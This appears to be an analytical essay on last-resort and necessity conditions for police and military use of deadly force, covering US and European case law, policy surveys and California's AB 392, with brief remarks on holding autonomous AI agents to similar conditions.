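# Last-resort conditions on the use of force: whether they hold up in practice, and whether AI actions can be held to them

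## What a last-resort condition says and who checks it

A last-resort condition is a rule that permits a drastic action only if the actor has tried less harmful options or none of them could work. The best-known examples govern deadly force, meaning force with a substantial risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. Many police departments allow officers to shoot only as a last resort, and usually also require that the person pose an imminent threat, meaning a danger of death or serious injury so close that waiting would forfeit the chance to prevent it. Soldiers work under related but often looser rules. Courts, prosecutors and investigators have spent decades interpreting these rules after someone has died. The same kind of condition is an obvious candidate for AI systems that act on their own, and the human record is the best available guide to how well it would work.

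### The parts of a clause

In an invented case, a police officer answers a call about a man shouting in a car park at night. The man is holding a kitchen knife and stands eight metres away. The officer has a pistol and a stun gun, could step behind a parked van, and has a colleague two minutes away. The officer tells the man to drop the knife, the man takes two steps forward, and the officer shoots him. Under the department's rule, officers may use deadly force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when no reasonable alternative exists.

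To decide whether the officer kept that rule, a reviewer has to settle four questions. The first is whether the man posed a threat, meaning that he could have killed or maimed someone and was going to. The second is how soon an attack would come, since two steps across eight metres might be the start of one or might be nothing. The third is what alternatives the officer had, which here include the stun gun, the van, the colleague and more talking. The fourth is whether to judge the other three by what this officer honestly believed, by what a reasonable officer in the same spot would have believed, or by what the footage shows a week later. If the knife turns out to have been a comb, there was no threat by the third standard, but there may still have been one by the first two.

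Some parts of the condition are much easier to check than others. A camera can record the distance and the timing, but a reviewer has to estimate what would have happened if the officer had stepped behind the van. Often the main witness to the options is the person who decided against them.

*Deadly Discretion*, a comparison of the written policies of 20 large US cities with international human rights standards, divides necessity along similar lines. Its graders gave ten points each for requiring an immediate threat, a specific threat of serious harm, and last resort. All 20 cities set the viewpoint the same way, by requiring a reasonable belief or probable cause. Wording on last resort varied most. Dallas used the phrase itself. Fort Worth got the same ten points for telling officers to use de-escalation techniques "whenever possible and appropriate", which is a feasibility qualifier, or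 wording that excuses the actor from trying an alternative. Houston, which asked officers only to keep assessing the situation and adjust their force, got no points. The grades therefore record whether a policy has some last-resort language, and a clause with a broad exception can score as well as one with no exception.

The model policy in the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Firearms and Other Deadly Force* is at the strict end of the range. It allows an officer to shoot only after exhausting the available non-deadly options, and only when absolutely necessary to protect the officer or someone else. Even then, much depends on what "available" means, for example whether it includes a colleague who is two minutes away.

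### Garner, Graham and the American minimum

Two Supreme Court cases set the minimum constitutional limits on the use of force in the United States. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose from a burglary call in Memphis in October 1974. Officer Elton Hymon went behind the house and saw 15-year-old Edward Garner crouching at a six-foot fence. With a flashlight, he could see the boy's face and hands, and he was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. When Garner started to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. A Tennessee statute allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest a fleeing suspect.

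Hymon had a reasonable argument that he had run out of alternatives. He testified that his partner did not know where he was, that his boots and equipment would have slowed him at the fence, and that Garner could have outrun him. The trial judge agreed that shooting was the only practicable way to prevent the escape. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding and assumed that a later arrest was unlikely, but it still ruled the shooting unconstitutional by six votes to three because nothing suggested that Garner was dangerous. Hymon's shot may have been the last resort for catching a burglar, but it did not protect anyone's life. "Last resort" therefore means little unless someone specifies what the force is meant to achieve.

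Under Garner, an officer who shoots to stop an escape needs probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a serious danger of killing or badly hurting the officer or someone else. Probable cause means roughly a fair probability, given the facts known at the time. The shot must be necessary to prevent the escape, and the officer must give a warning "where feasible". The officer can infer the danger from a violent crime the suspect has already committed, even without any sign that he is about to hurt someone.

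Tennessee and the city of Memphis objected that such a rule would require officers to make split-second judgments about facts they could not know. The justices answered that police already make similarly hard judgments in other situations, and that most departments had adopted similar limits without evident trouble. By 1982, only 7.5 percent of departmental and municipal policies explicitly allowed deadly force against any fleeing felon.

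The other case involved physical force but no shooting. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, hurried out of a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, when he saw the queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in. Other officers handcuffed him, shoved his face against the hood and refused him the juice that a friend had brought. His injuries included a broken foot. The lower courts had considered, among other factors, whether the officers acted "maliciously and sadistically". In the 1989 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Graham v. Connor* (2024), the Supreme Court replaced that inquiry with a standard of objective reasonableness. Courts must judge whether a reasonable officer on the scene, facing the same facts and without the benefit of hindsight, could have used the force. The officer's motives are irrelevant to that judgment, although evidence of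 ill will may affect whether a jury believes the officer's account.

Graham covers all force in arrests and stops, deadly or not. Of the four parts, it fixes the viewpoint firmly but gives the alternatives a minor place. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, and its model jury instruction, *9.27 Particular Rights—Fourth Amendment—Unreasonable Seizure of Person—Excessive Force*, lists the availability of other methods as one optional item among more than a dozen that jurors may weigh. Immediate threat matters most, and officers facing one "need not avail themselves of the least intrusive means". (In 2025, in Barnes v. Felix, the Supreme Court required judges to look beyond the moment of the threat.) Federal constitutional law therefore treats last resort as a factor to weigh rather than a condition, so the officer in the car park could win the lawsuit even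 though he had a stun gun and didn't use it.

In *Part II*, instructors at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC) present the same three factors, the severity of the crime, the threat and the resistance, as "a checklist of possible justifications for using force". That is a fair description of a balancing test, but it also gives officers, before any incident, the terms in which to explain their actions afterwards.

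Many departments set a stricter standard than Graham, usually by replacing "reasonable" with "necessary". Reasonable force is any force a sensible officer might have chosen, so several different choices can be reasonable in the same situation. Force is necessary only if the officer could not have achieved a lawful aim without it. If stepping behind the van would have kept everyone safe, the shot in the car park was unnecessary, though a jury might still find it reasonable. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Authorization and Standard for the Use of Force* treats Graham as a threshold for liability that departments have mistaken for a rule of conduct. By the center's count, 48 percent of departments in the 100 largest US cities had adopted some version of a necessity standard by 2023, and California moved its statute in that direction in 2019. The center adds proportionality as a separate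 requirement, because force can be the only way to complete an arrest for petty theft and still be far too much.

The two standards are less distinct than advocates of necessity suggest. The center itself explains that officers may use only the minimum force that they *believe* is feasible. A reviewer then has to ask whether that belief was reasonable, so much of the Graham test still applies.

### Stricter words abroad

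International standards focus on the alternatives to force. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana as guidance for governments, allow force only when non-violent methods "remain ineffective or without any promise" of success. A witness or a camera may confirm an officer's claim that other methods were ineffective. But the claim that they held no promise is a prediction, and nobody can test it once the officer has fired.

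The principles also limit when officers may use firearms. They may fire only to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent certain grave crimes, or to arrest a dangerous person who resists or prevent that person's escape, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional killing is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Even these rules allow for what is feasible, since officers must warn before firing unless a warning would endanger someone or would be "clearly inappropriate or pointless in the circumstances".

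Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the states that have joined it, permits force that results in death only when the force is "no more than absolutely necessary" for defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, or quelling a riot. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025), "absolutely" means that the test of necessity is stricter than the one the Convention applies to limits on rights such as free expression. The judges also examine how commanders planned and controlled the operation, so a state can lose a case over decisions made hours before anyone fired. The result would be the same on Garner's facts, because police may not risk killing a suspect who they know threatens nobody and has committed no violent offence, even if he escapes as a result.

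The European test is softer than the American one in one respect, because it judges necessity by what the officer honestly believed. In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. An outside party asked the judges to measure an officer's honest belief against an objective standard, and they declined. The Law Gazette's *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom* (2016) summarizes the main question as whether the person honestly and genuinely believed that force was necessary. Good reasons still matter, because judges will struggle to accept that a belief was honest if the officer had none. But the judges assess those reasons from the officer's point of view, so a requirement that force be "absolutely" necessary can be less strict than it sounds.

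### Soldiers

Rules of engagement are the orders that tell soldiers when and against whom they may use force. They reflect policy and operational aims as well as law. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) lists among their purposes passing guidance from the president down to deployed units and controlling the transition from peace to combat. Under the standing rules for US forces, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff maintains, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a "hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack, and hostile intent is a sign that one is imminent. A soldier at a checkpoint who must judge the intent behind a car that has not slowed down is in roughly the same position as the officer in the car park.

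Critics think the rule permits force too readily. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) calls hostile intent excessively subjective and the rule's definition of "imminent" overbroad. Gaston (2017), however, notes that most European states derive their soldiers' right of self-defense from domestic law and interpret it more narrowly, which can leave troops unable to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats, including threats to the civilians they are there to protect.

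Soldiers also use force outside self-defense, and the law of armed conflict does not generally require last resort against enemy fighters. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant who is asleep or walking away, without warning him or first trying to capture him, because his role in the fighting makes him a lawful target. The combatant becomes protected when he surrenders or when wounds or sickness put him out of action. Some humanitarian lawyers argue for a duty to capture when that would be easy and safe, but this is contested. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* says the two bodies of law must be kept separate. Under that distinction, a soldier who shoots a criminal attacker during an occupation, in a matter unrelated to the conflict, gets the right to do so from law other than the rules on hostilities. An investigator therefore has to decide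 which rule governed a shooting before asking whether the soldier obeyed it.

### Who looks at it afterwards

Several reviewers with different powers may examine the same use of force. A finding that force was "out of policy" means it broke the agency's own rules, whether or not it broke the law.

| Reviewer | Question | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | What happened, on the first accounts? | Secures evidence, takes statements, refers the case upward |
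| Internal affairs or a firearms board | Did the officer break department rules? | Finds the force in or out of policy; recommends or imposes discipline |
| Prosecutor, sometimes with a grand jury | Is there a crime to prove beyond reasonable doubt? | Files charges or declines |
| Civil court | Did the force violate the person's rights, more likely than not? | Awards damages |
| Outside monitor or inspector general | Does the agency investigate honestly and follow its own rules? | Audits files, publishes findings, recommends changes; seldom disciplines anyone |
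| Military investigator | What happened, and did the troops follow the law and their orders? | Reports to a commander, who decides what to do |

Garner's death went through most of these reviews. The Memphis police firearms board and a grand jury both took no action. A federal trial judge ruled for every defendant. The appeals court first held that Hymon was immune because he had relied on the statute in good faith. It later held that the killing violated the Constitution, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed more than ten years after the shooting. The reviewers largely agreed about what had happened behind the house but applied different rules to it, and none of them imposed any penalty on Hymon.

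Such splits still occur. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2* page lists an October 2026 decision about two Dutch police officers whose gunfire endangered a man's life. A Dutch court had recognized the shooting as illegal, but nobody prosecuted the officers. The two outcomes can be consistent, because a shooting may be unlawful without being a provable crime.

All these reviewers depend on a record, and much of it comes from the person under review. All 20 cities in *Deadly Discretion* require an internal report after any use of lethal force, but a form that asks which de-escalation tactics the officer tried, and whether the officer considered retreating, is far more useful to a reviewer than one that asks for a narrative. Two of the international standards include measures to compensate for the actor's control over the evidence. The United Nations principles call for independent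 authorities that can take jurisdiction. When events lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, as with a death in custody, the European Court of Human Rights shifts the burden to the state, which must produce a satisfactory and convincing explanation. The judges may draw inferences against the state if it withholds documents.

### What it means for a condition to hold up

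A last-resort condition can fail at several points between the rulebook and the disciplinary hearing, so asking whether it "works" is too vague. It holds up to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. It changes conduct beforehand. People who work under it use deadly force less often, or in different situations, than they otherwise would.
2. Different reviewers read it alike when they apply it to the same facts.
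3. Reviewers detect breaches, including those in which the actor has offered a plausible account.
4. Detection has consequences for the actor or the agency.

A condition can pass some of these tests and fail others. A department might cut its shootings through training alone while its review board clears every officer. Another might punish every breach it finds but find very few. Disagreement among reviewers counts against a condition only if they were answering the same question, and the Memphis firearms board and the Supreme Court were answering different ones.

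An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out tasks by acting through software or machines, could operate under the same sort of clause. For example, it might have permission to cut a hospital off from the internet only if an attack is about to cause serious harm and nothing milder would stop it. The agent would assess the threat, the time left and the alternatives, and it might also write the log that a person later uses to judge those assessments. If no other record exists, the reviewer can do little more than check whether the agent's account is internally consistent.

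## How written policies and courts interpret the conditions

Just over half of the largest American police departments now describe deadly force as a last resort, but what the phrase requires of officers varies between departments. Judges also interpret "necessary", "imminent" and "reasonable" differently, and they sometimes disagree about a shooting even after watching the same video.

### Counting last-resort clauses

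Sutton and Dahir (2025), in *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, reviewed the force policies of the 100 largest US cities, collected through 2023, and found that 54 of the cities make deadly force a last resort. The 48 percent figure for necessity standards given earlier comes from the same survey. Osagie Obasogie and Zachary Newman, in 2017 and 2019 articles on the policies of the 75 largest cities, found a much lower share, with 31 percent requiring officers to exhaust alternatives before using force.

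Some of that difference is probably real change. Among the 89 departments for which Sutton and Dahir had data from both 2015–16 and 2023, the share requiring de-escalation before force rose from 31 to 79 percent. But the two teams studied different sets of cities and asked different questions about the policies, so their figures do not establish a rise from 31 to 54 percent.

Sutton and Dahir's team used 22 yes-or-no questions to code 11,634 pages of regulations. To get a yes on last resort, a policy had to permit deadly force only "when all other options have been exhausted", but the coders accepted milder wording. Milwaukee's policy uses the phrase "last resort" and Seattle's reserves deadly force for "the most extreme circumstances", and both got a yes. So did Glendale, Arizona, although Sutton and Dahir quote its policy elsewhere as an example of less restrictive guidance. Houston also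 got a yes, whereas *Deadly Discretion* gave it no points for last resort in 2020. Houston may have rewritten its policy in between, or the two teams may have read similar words differently.

As with the grades in *Deadly Discretion*, the same "yes" can cover quite different duties. A department may require officers to try lesser means, require them only to consider lesser means, or call deadly force a last resort to convey how serious it is while leaving the decision to the officer. The officer in the previous section who shot a man who had a knife in a car park, while carrying an unused stun gun, would have broken a rule that required him to try the stun gun first. He might have complied with a rule that required him only to consider it, but his own word would be the only evidence that he had.

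Los Angeles is coded "no" in the necessity column. Yet its rule at the time of a 2020 shooting, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Estate of Hernandez v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), allowed lethal force only when necessary to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The mismatch probably arose because the coders asked about the standard for force in general, and Los Angeles required necessity only for lethal force.

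In the city-by-city table in Sutton and Dahir's appendix, whether a city has a last-resort clause is essentially unrelated to whether it has a necessity standard. By a tally of that table, 26 cities have both, 24 have neither, 28 have only a last-resort clause and 22 have only a necessity standard. With the same overall rates, about 26 cities would have both by chance. This suggests that "last resort" and "necessary" do not express one underlying commitment.

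The same state statute on deadly force binds every officer in the table's 16 California cities. Ten of these cities are marked yes for necessity and four are marked yes for last resort. A policy count measures what departments wrote down, which can differ a good deal from the law their officers work under.

The wording of police policies also influences the law. Obasogie and Newman argue that departments copy the vague constitutional standard into their manuals, that courts then defer to the manuals when deciding what is reasonable, and that police preferences thereby become constitutional law. This does happen, but it can also make the law stricter, depending on what the manuals contain. In Garner, for instance, the justices relied on limits that most departments had already adopted.

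### What California put in and took out

California's Assembly Bill 392 is useful because its original draft and final text both survive, along with a fairly clear account of why they differ. Assemblymember Shirley Weber introduced the bill in February 2019, eleven months after Sacramento officers fired about twenty shots at Stephon Clark, a 22-year-old who was holding a phone. The existing law on killings by officers dated from 1872 and excused those "necessarily committed" in arresting a fleeing felon, even if the felon posed no danger.

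The table compares the draft reprinted by Machefsky (2021), in *The California Act to Save [Black] Lives?*, with the final text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 392* (2019).

| Point | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "necessary" | A reasonable officer would conclude that there was "no reasonable alternative" that would prevent death or serious injury | No definition |
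| Alternatives | Officers must try to control the incident through time, distance, communication and repositioning whenever that is safe, feasible and reasonable | Officers "shall use other available resources and techniques" if reasonably safe and feasible; the words appear among the legislature's findings |
| Imminence | A threat of imminent death or serious injury | An imminent threat of death or serious injury, with the same definition of "imminent" |
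| The officer's earlier conduct | Part of the circumstances, as "tactical conduct and decisions"; no justification defense to manslaughter if the officer's criminal negligence created the need to shoot | Part of the circumstances, as "the conduct of the officer and the subject"; no negligence clause |
| Where the new test for defensive shootings applies | Civil and disciplinary cases only | Criminal cases too |

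Machefsky reports that legislators dropped the definition of "necessary", the de-escalation duty and the negligence clause to win over the police lobby. The lobby then withdrew its opposition, and Black Lives Matter withdrew its support. In one respect, shown in the last row of the table, the enacted version went further than Weber's draft. The draft would have left ordinary self-defense law in place when prosecutors charged an officer over a defensive shooting, while the enacted version made the new necessity test part of the criminal law.

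The strict definition of "imminent" did not change during the bargaining. The person must have the present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause death or serious injury immediately. A fear of future harm does not count, "no matter how great the fear and no matter how great the likelihood". The police lobby evidently accepted this, but it would not accept a definition of "necessary" that let a prosecutor list the things an officer could have done instead. The California Globe's *Police Use of Force Bill is ‘Epitome of Second Guessing’ by Lawmakers* quotes an opposing attorney's objection that "necessary" had always been the standard and that the bill sought to redefine it as the absence of any reasonable alternative.

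Lawyers disagree about how much the deletion matters. *Defining Necessary Deadly Force for Police*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that it matters little. It reasons that if officers "shall use" other techniques when these are reasonably safe and feasible, then an officer who skips a feasible technique has used unnecessary force, which in effect restores the deleted definition. The note adds that nothing in the legislative record shows that lawmakers rejected the substance of the definition. It also cites Washington State, which kept a definition in its own statute, under which force is necessary when "no reasonably effective alternative" appeared to exist.

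The textual argument is a good one. But findings at the head of a statute usually guide judges without binding anyone, and a court may reasonably ask why both sides fought so hard over words that made no difference. Some legislators evidently thought they did make a difference. In June 2020 an amended draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1709* (2020), would have put the phrase "no reasonable alternative" into the statute. (Whether the 2019 law reduced killings is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

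### How far back a court looks

A threat can look imminent or avoidable depending on how far back the reviewer looks. On 28 April 2016 Officer Roberto Felix Jr. stopped Ashtian Barnes on a Houston highway because Barnes's rental car had unpaid tolls. Barnes switched off the engine, and Felix later told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine, and the car began to move. Felix drew his gun, jumped onto the doorsill, shouted twice at Barnes not to move and fired two shots into the car. His head was above the roof and he could not see inside. He fired about three seconds after the car began to move and about two seconds after he jumped onto the sill. Barnes died at the scene.

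The federal trial court in Texas and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above it, applied the "moment of threat" rule. Under that rule, judges asked only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led him to fire, not how he had come to be in danger. They took this moment to be the two seconds Felix spent on the doorsill. He was clinging to a moving car and obviously in danger, so he won. Judge Patrick Higginbotham, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, also wrote a separate one criticizing the rule and saying he would have ruled against Felix without it.

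In May 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court cannot weigh all the circumstances "if it has put on chronological blinders". Earlier events matter because they affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones. An officer who has spent ten minutes talking calmly with a driver should read a sudden hand movement differently from one who has just arrived. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Felix's shots were reasonable.

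*Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned only timing and did not settle whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, which lawyers call officer-created danger, counts against him. A court can look at the whole stop, note that Felix jumped onto the car, and still not count the jump against him.

Those who would count an officer's role in creating the danger argue that he should not be able to manufacture his own justification. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Barnes v. Felix*, a summary by a legal group that filed a brief for Barnes's mother, says the old rule protected officers who respond unreasonably to "crises of their own creation". Opponents argue that almost any danger an officer faces follows from some earlier police decision, since approaching people is part of the job. If officers lost the right to self-defense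 after any tactical mistake, one who had parked badly could be sued for defending himself against a stabbing.

In County of Los Angeles v. Mendez (2017), the Supreme Court rejected one way of holding officers responsible for their conduct before they use force, the Ninth Circuit's "provocation" doctrine. Under that doctrine, an officer who intentionally or recklessly provoked a violent confrontation by violating someone's constitutional rights was liable for the resulting force, even if the force was reasonable when used. The Court objected to using one violation to establish another. The decision does not prevent courts from treating careless tactics as one factor among many. California's statute supports that approach in state cases by listing the officer's conduct before the shooting among the relevant circumstances.

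In a concurrence, four justices signaled how they would approach such facts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for them, listed an officer's choices when a driver pulls away: let him go, chase him, shoot at the tires, or try to stop the car by jumping on or reaching in. Each carries risks, which he urged judges to appreciate. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Barnes v. Felix*, objects that the concurrence treats Barnes as a fleeing driver. In the Supreme Court's earlier cases on fleeing drivers, the cars were going 85 or 100 miles an hour, while Barnes's car moved for only about five seconds. The comment describes his conduct instead as noncompliance, which does not justify deadly force on its own.

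The label could decide many cases. A longer window lets courts consider the suspect's earlier behavior as well as the officer's, so it does not automatically help the family. In Minnesota, courts found the force reasonable in a 2023 shooting, in which a state trooper shot Ricky Cobb as he tried to drive away while another trooper was leaning into his car. The Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Police1's *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal, ending lawsuit against Minn. troopers* (2026). The refusal set no precedent, but it ended the family's lawsuit a year and a half after *Barnes*.

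### Six shots in six seconds

If a threat justifies the first shot, someone still has to decide when that justification ends. The Ninth Circuit had to decide this for a shooting that lasted 6.2 seconds.

On 22 April 2020, Los Angeles police officer Toni McBride and her partner came upon a multi-car crash. Bystanders told them that the man who had caused it was in his truck with a knife, threatening to kill himself. McBride asked her partner about "less lethal" options. She had a taser and pepper spray, and the patrol car had a launcher for rubber projectiles. Daniel Hernandez climbed out of the truck and walked toward her from about 43 feet away, holding what turned out to be a box cutter. She backed up ten feet and told him several times to stop and drop the knife. When he was about 36 feet away, she fired twice.

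Hernandez fell, rolled onto his hands and knees and started to push himself up. About two and a half seconds after the first pair of shots, McBride fired two more. Hernandez dropped onto his back and curled up with his arms around his knees. As he rolled away from her, 1.4 seconds after the second pair, she fired a third pair. The sixth bullet hit his head and killed him at once. He might have survived the most serious of the earlier wounds.

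The Ninth Circuit judged each pair of shots separately. It held the first two reasonable as a matter of law, because Hernandez was advancing with a blade and ignoring orders. It also held the next two reasonable, because he was getting up, though it called them a closer question. A jury could find the last two unreasonable, because by then he was on the ground and far out of reach.

The judges accepted that McBride could have kept backing up and used a parked car as cover, but they gave this little weight because officers need not choose the least intrusive means. They questioned the last two shots because the threat might have ended. The city's Board of Police Commissioners had reached much the same result under a stricter rule. It found the fifth and sixth shots out of policy because Hernandez was no longer in a position to resume his advance.

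Every judge had the same footage, from McBride's body camera, her vehicle's camera and a bystander's phone. Neither side disputed its accuracy, but the judges disagreed about what it showed. The majority saw a wounded man curled up and possibly convulsing. Judge Ryan Nelson, who dissented on this point, saw an armed man turning back toward the officers and starting to push himself up on one arm. Because McBride fired the six shots in six seconds, he thought she had no duty to stop and reassess. The majority answered that under such a rule, an officer who fired fast enough could keep any jury from considering whether the danger had passed.

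Even if an officer used excessive force, qualified immunity protects the officer from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. The judges held, six to five, that a 2017 ruling about a knife-wielding man shot while on the ground had clearly established this. Judge Daniel Collins, who dissented on immunity, agreed that a jury could find McBride's last shots unreasonable but thought the 2017 case was too different to have clearly established that they were unlawful.

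Los Angeles relied on Barnes when it asked the Supreme Court to review the family's case. Its petition, summarized in SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Estate of Hernandez*, argued that the Ninth Circuit had split a six-second event into segments and so adopted an even more extreme moment-of-threat rule. The family's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replied that the real dispute was over the facts. Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer* (2026) reports that the justices declined to take the case on 22 June 2026, which left the claim over the last two shots for a jury to decide.

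The city confuses the facts a court may consider with the acts it must judge. A court can judge whether the fifth shot was justified in light of everything that happened before it. The more serious worry is that a judge who can pause the video may forget how little time 1.4 seconds is for a person to notice a change, understand it and stop a movement already under way.

### Planning and honest belief

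The European Court of Human Rights begins its review of a use of force much earlier. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. Their commanders had told them that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, and the soldiers fired when the suspects seemed to reach for a button. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

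In McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom (1995), the judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, so the soldiers' own actions did not violate the right to life. But by ten votes to nine, the judges held that the state had violated it. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had presented guesses about the bomb to the soldiers as near-certainties, with too little allowance for error. And the soldiers had been trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. The nine dissenters thought the majority was judging the operation with hindsight. For example, letting the suspects in may have looked sensible to officials who feared they lacked the evidence to hold them.

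McCann in effect applies the doctrine of officer-created danger to the institution. The soldier who fired keeps his defense, and the court examines whether others put him in a position where firing seemed to be the only choice. The court also has better evidence on this question, because briefings, intelligence reports and orders exist before the shooting and the soldier did not write them, while his belief at the moment of firing is hard to test.

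The later case of Armani Da Silva (2016) shows how far the honest-belief standard protects individuals. It concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom London police mistook for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but they prosecuted the Metropolitan Police as an organization for failing to protect public safety, and a jury convicted it in 2007. De Menezes's cousin argued in Strasbourg that English law was too lenient because it excuses a sincere mistake even when it is unreasonable. The judges found no violation by thirteen votes to four. They considered the English test close enough to their own.

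British police discipline has also shifted on how to treat mistaken beliefs. In December 2015 a Metropolitan Police officer known as W80 shot Jermaine Baker, who was sitting in a car in north London as part of a plot to free a prisoner. The officer said he thought Baker was reaching for a gun, but Baker was unarmed. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that misconduct panels in such cases should apply the civil law test, under which a mistaken belief excuses the officer only if it was both honest and reasonable. In October 2025 the government announced that it would change the test to the criminal one, under which an honest mistake can be enough even if it was unreasonable.

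The difference matters most for an officer who is sincere but careless. Under the civil test, a panel can use the radio log and the briefing to judge his account against what he should have noticed. Under the criminal test, those records only help show whether he is telling the truth about what he believed. A condition tied to honest belief therefore depends more on the actor's own account than one tied to reasonable belief, even if the wording is otherwise identical.

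### Imminence without a date

In all these cases the danger, real or supposed, was seconds or minutes away. In 1841 the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, protesting a British raid on the steamboat Caroline, wrote that self-defense requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. Lawyers still quote his words as the classic account of imminence between states. The US government later loosened the requirement of immediate danger for killings by drone.

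A Justice Department white paper dated November 2011, which NBC News published in February 2013, presented a different view. It addressed when the government could lawfully kill a US citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied force. It set three conditions: an informed, high-level official had to determine that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to comply with the law of war. On paper, this is a last-resort condition, because the threat must be imminent and the alternative, capture, must be unavailable.

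The explanation of "imminent" removed most of the time limit. Officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. They could treat the threat as imminent if the person had recently taken part in activities that posed a threat of attack and no evidence suggested that he had given them up. "Infeasible" was also flexible. Capture could count as infeasible if it would put American personnel at undue risk, if the host country refused consent, or if it could not happen within the relevant window of opportunity.

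The government had a serious argument. A group that plots continually may give no warning before a particular attack, and a leader in hiding may be within reach only once. If the purpose of requiring imminence is to make people wait until their last chance to prevent the harm, that chance could come months before the attack. Many philosophers and lawyers accept some version of this argument.

But the white paper went further than the argument requires. A last-chance test still needs evidence that a harm is coming and that no later chance to prevent it will arise. The white paper let officials infer the coming harm from the person's role and recent record, and it accepted a lack of contrary evidence in place of proof. It is hard to say what a target could have done to show that he posed no imminent threat, short of publicly renouncing al-Qaeda. The white paper also argued that courts should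 not supervise such predictive judgments. California's definition also uses the word "imminent", but it excludes future harm, however likely, and so would rule out the white paper's inference.

### Rules, standards and the case for open wording

Because words like "necessary" and "imminent" have been stretched so much, drafters might want to replace them with precise instructions. *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, sets out when that is worth doing. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while judges give a standard its content afterwards, by deciding whether someone drove at an excessive speed.

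A rule costs more to write than a standard because someone has to investigate and settle the details in advance, but it costs less to apply because people don't have to predict what a judge will decide and the judge doesn't have to work it out. In simplified form, suppose F is the extra cost of settling the details in advance, n is the number of times the question comes up, and s is the saving each time from having the answer ready. On cost alone, the rule is better when F < n × s, which is more likely when situations are frequent and similar than when they are rare or varied. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

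Kaplow treats this question as separate from how simple or detailed a rule is. Suppose a department forbade shooting at anyone with a knife who is more than seven metres away. That rule would be easy to apply and would have barred all six of McBride's shots, but it would also forbid shooting a man who is about to stab a child on the far side of a room. The department could add an exception for threats to bystanders, then one for thrown weapons, and so on. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, but each exception takes work to foresee, and much of that work is wasted if the situation never arises.

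This reasoning strongly supports open wording in deadly-force policy. American police shot and killed roughly 990 people in 2018, according to *Defining Necessary Deadly Force for Police*, and the country has about 18,000 police agencies. Most agencies will go years between fatal shootings, and no two shootings will be quite alike. A duty to exhaust every alternative, even infeasible ones, would oblige an officer to try a stun gun on someone who is already firing. A fixed list also encourages people to exploit its gaps.

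A more precise rule is not always stricter, either. The moment-of-threat rule was fairly precise and easy to apply, and it protected Felix by keeping relevant facts out of the case. The open-ended test that replaced it allows more scrutiny of what he did.

An open-ended condition burdens whoever has to enforce it, as qualified immunity shows especially clearly. Except in obvious cases, the general tests in Garner and Graham do not count as clear warning to an officer, so a family usually needs an earlier decision on similar facts. The six judges who denied McBride immunity had such a decision. Kaplow anticipated this process, in which a standard gradually becomes a rule as judges decide cases and later actors rely on the results. The process is slow when events are rare, and people harmed before the precedent exists may get nothing.

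Drafters can use different forms for different parts of the clause. Some situations are common and similar enough to justify a rule, such as reassessing once a person has fallen, not shooting someone who endangers only himself, or not stepping in front of a moving car. It is much harder to settle in advance whether a particular retreat or a few more minutes of talking would work. Thousands of copies of an AI agent may run under the same instructions and face the same decision, such as whether to shut down a server, so it could be worth putting more effort into specifying the conditions for AI agents beforehand, at least for situations that their developers can foresee.

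## Whether stricter conditions reduce killings

American police killed fewer people after the Supreme Court's decision in Tennessee v. Garner limited when they could shoot at fleeing suspects. The evidence that a duty to exhaust alternatives saves lives by itself is much weaker. Most of it comes from comparing departments that chose to adopt such a duty with departments that didn't.

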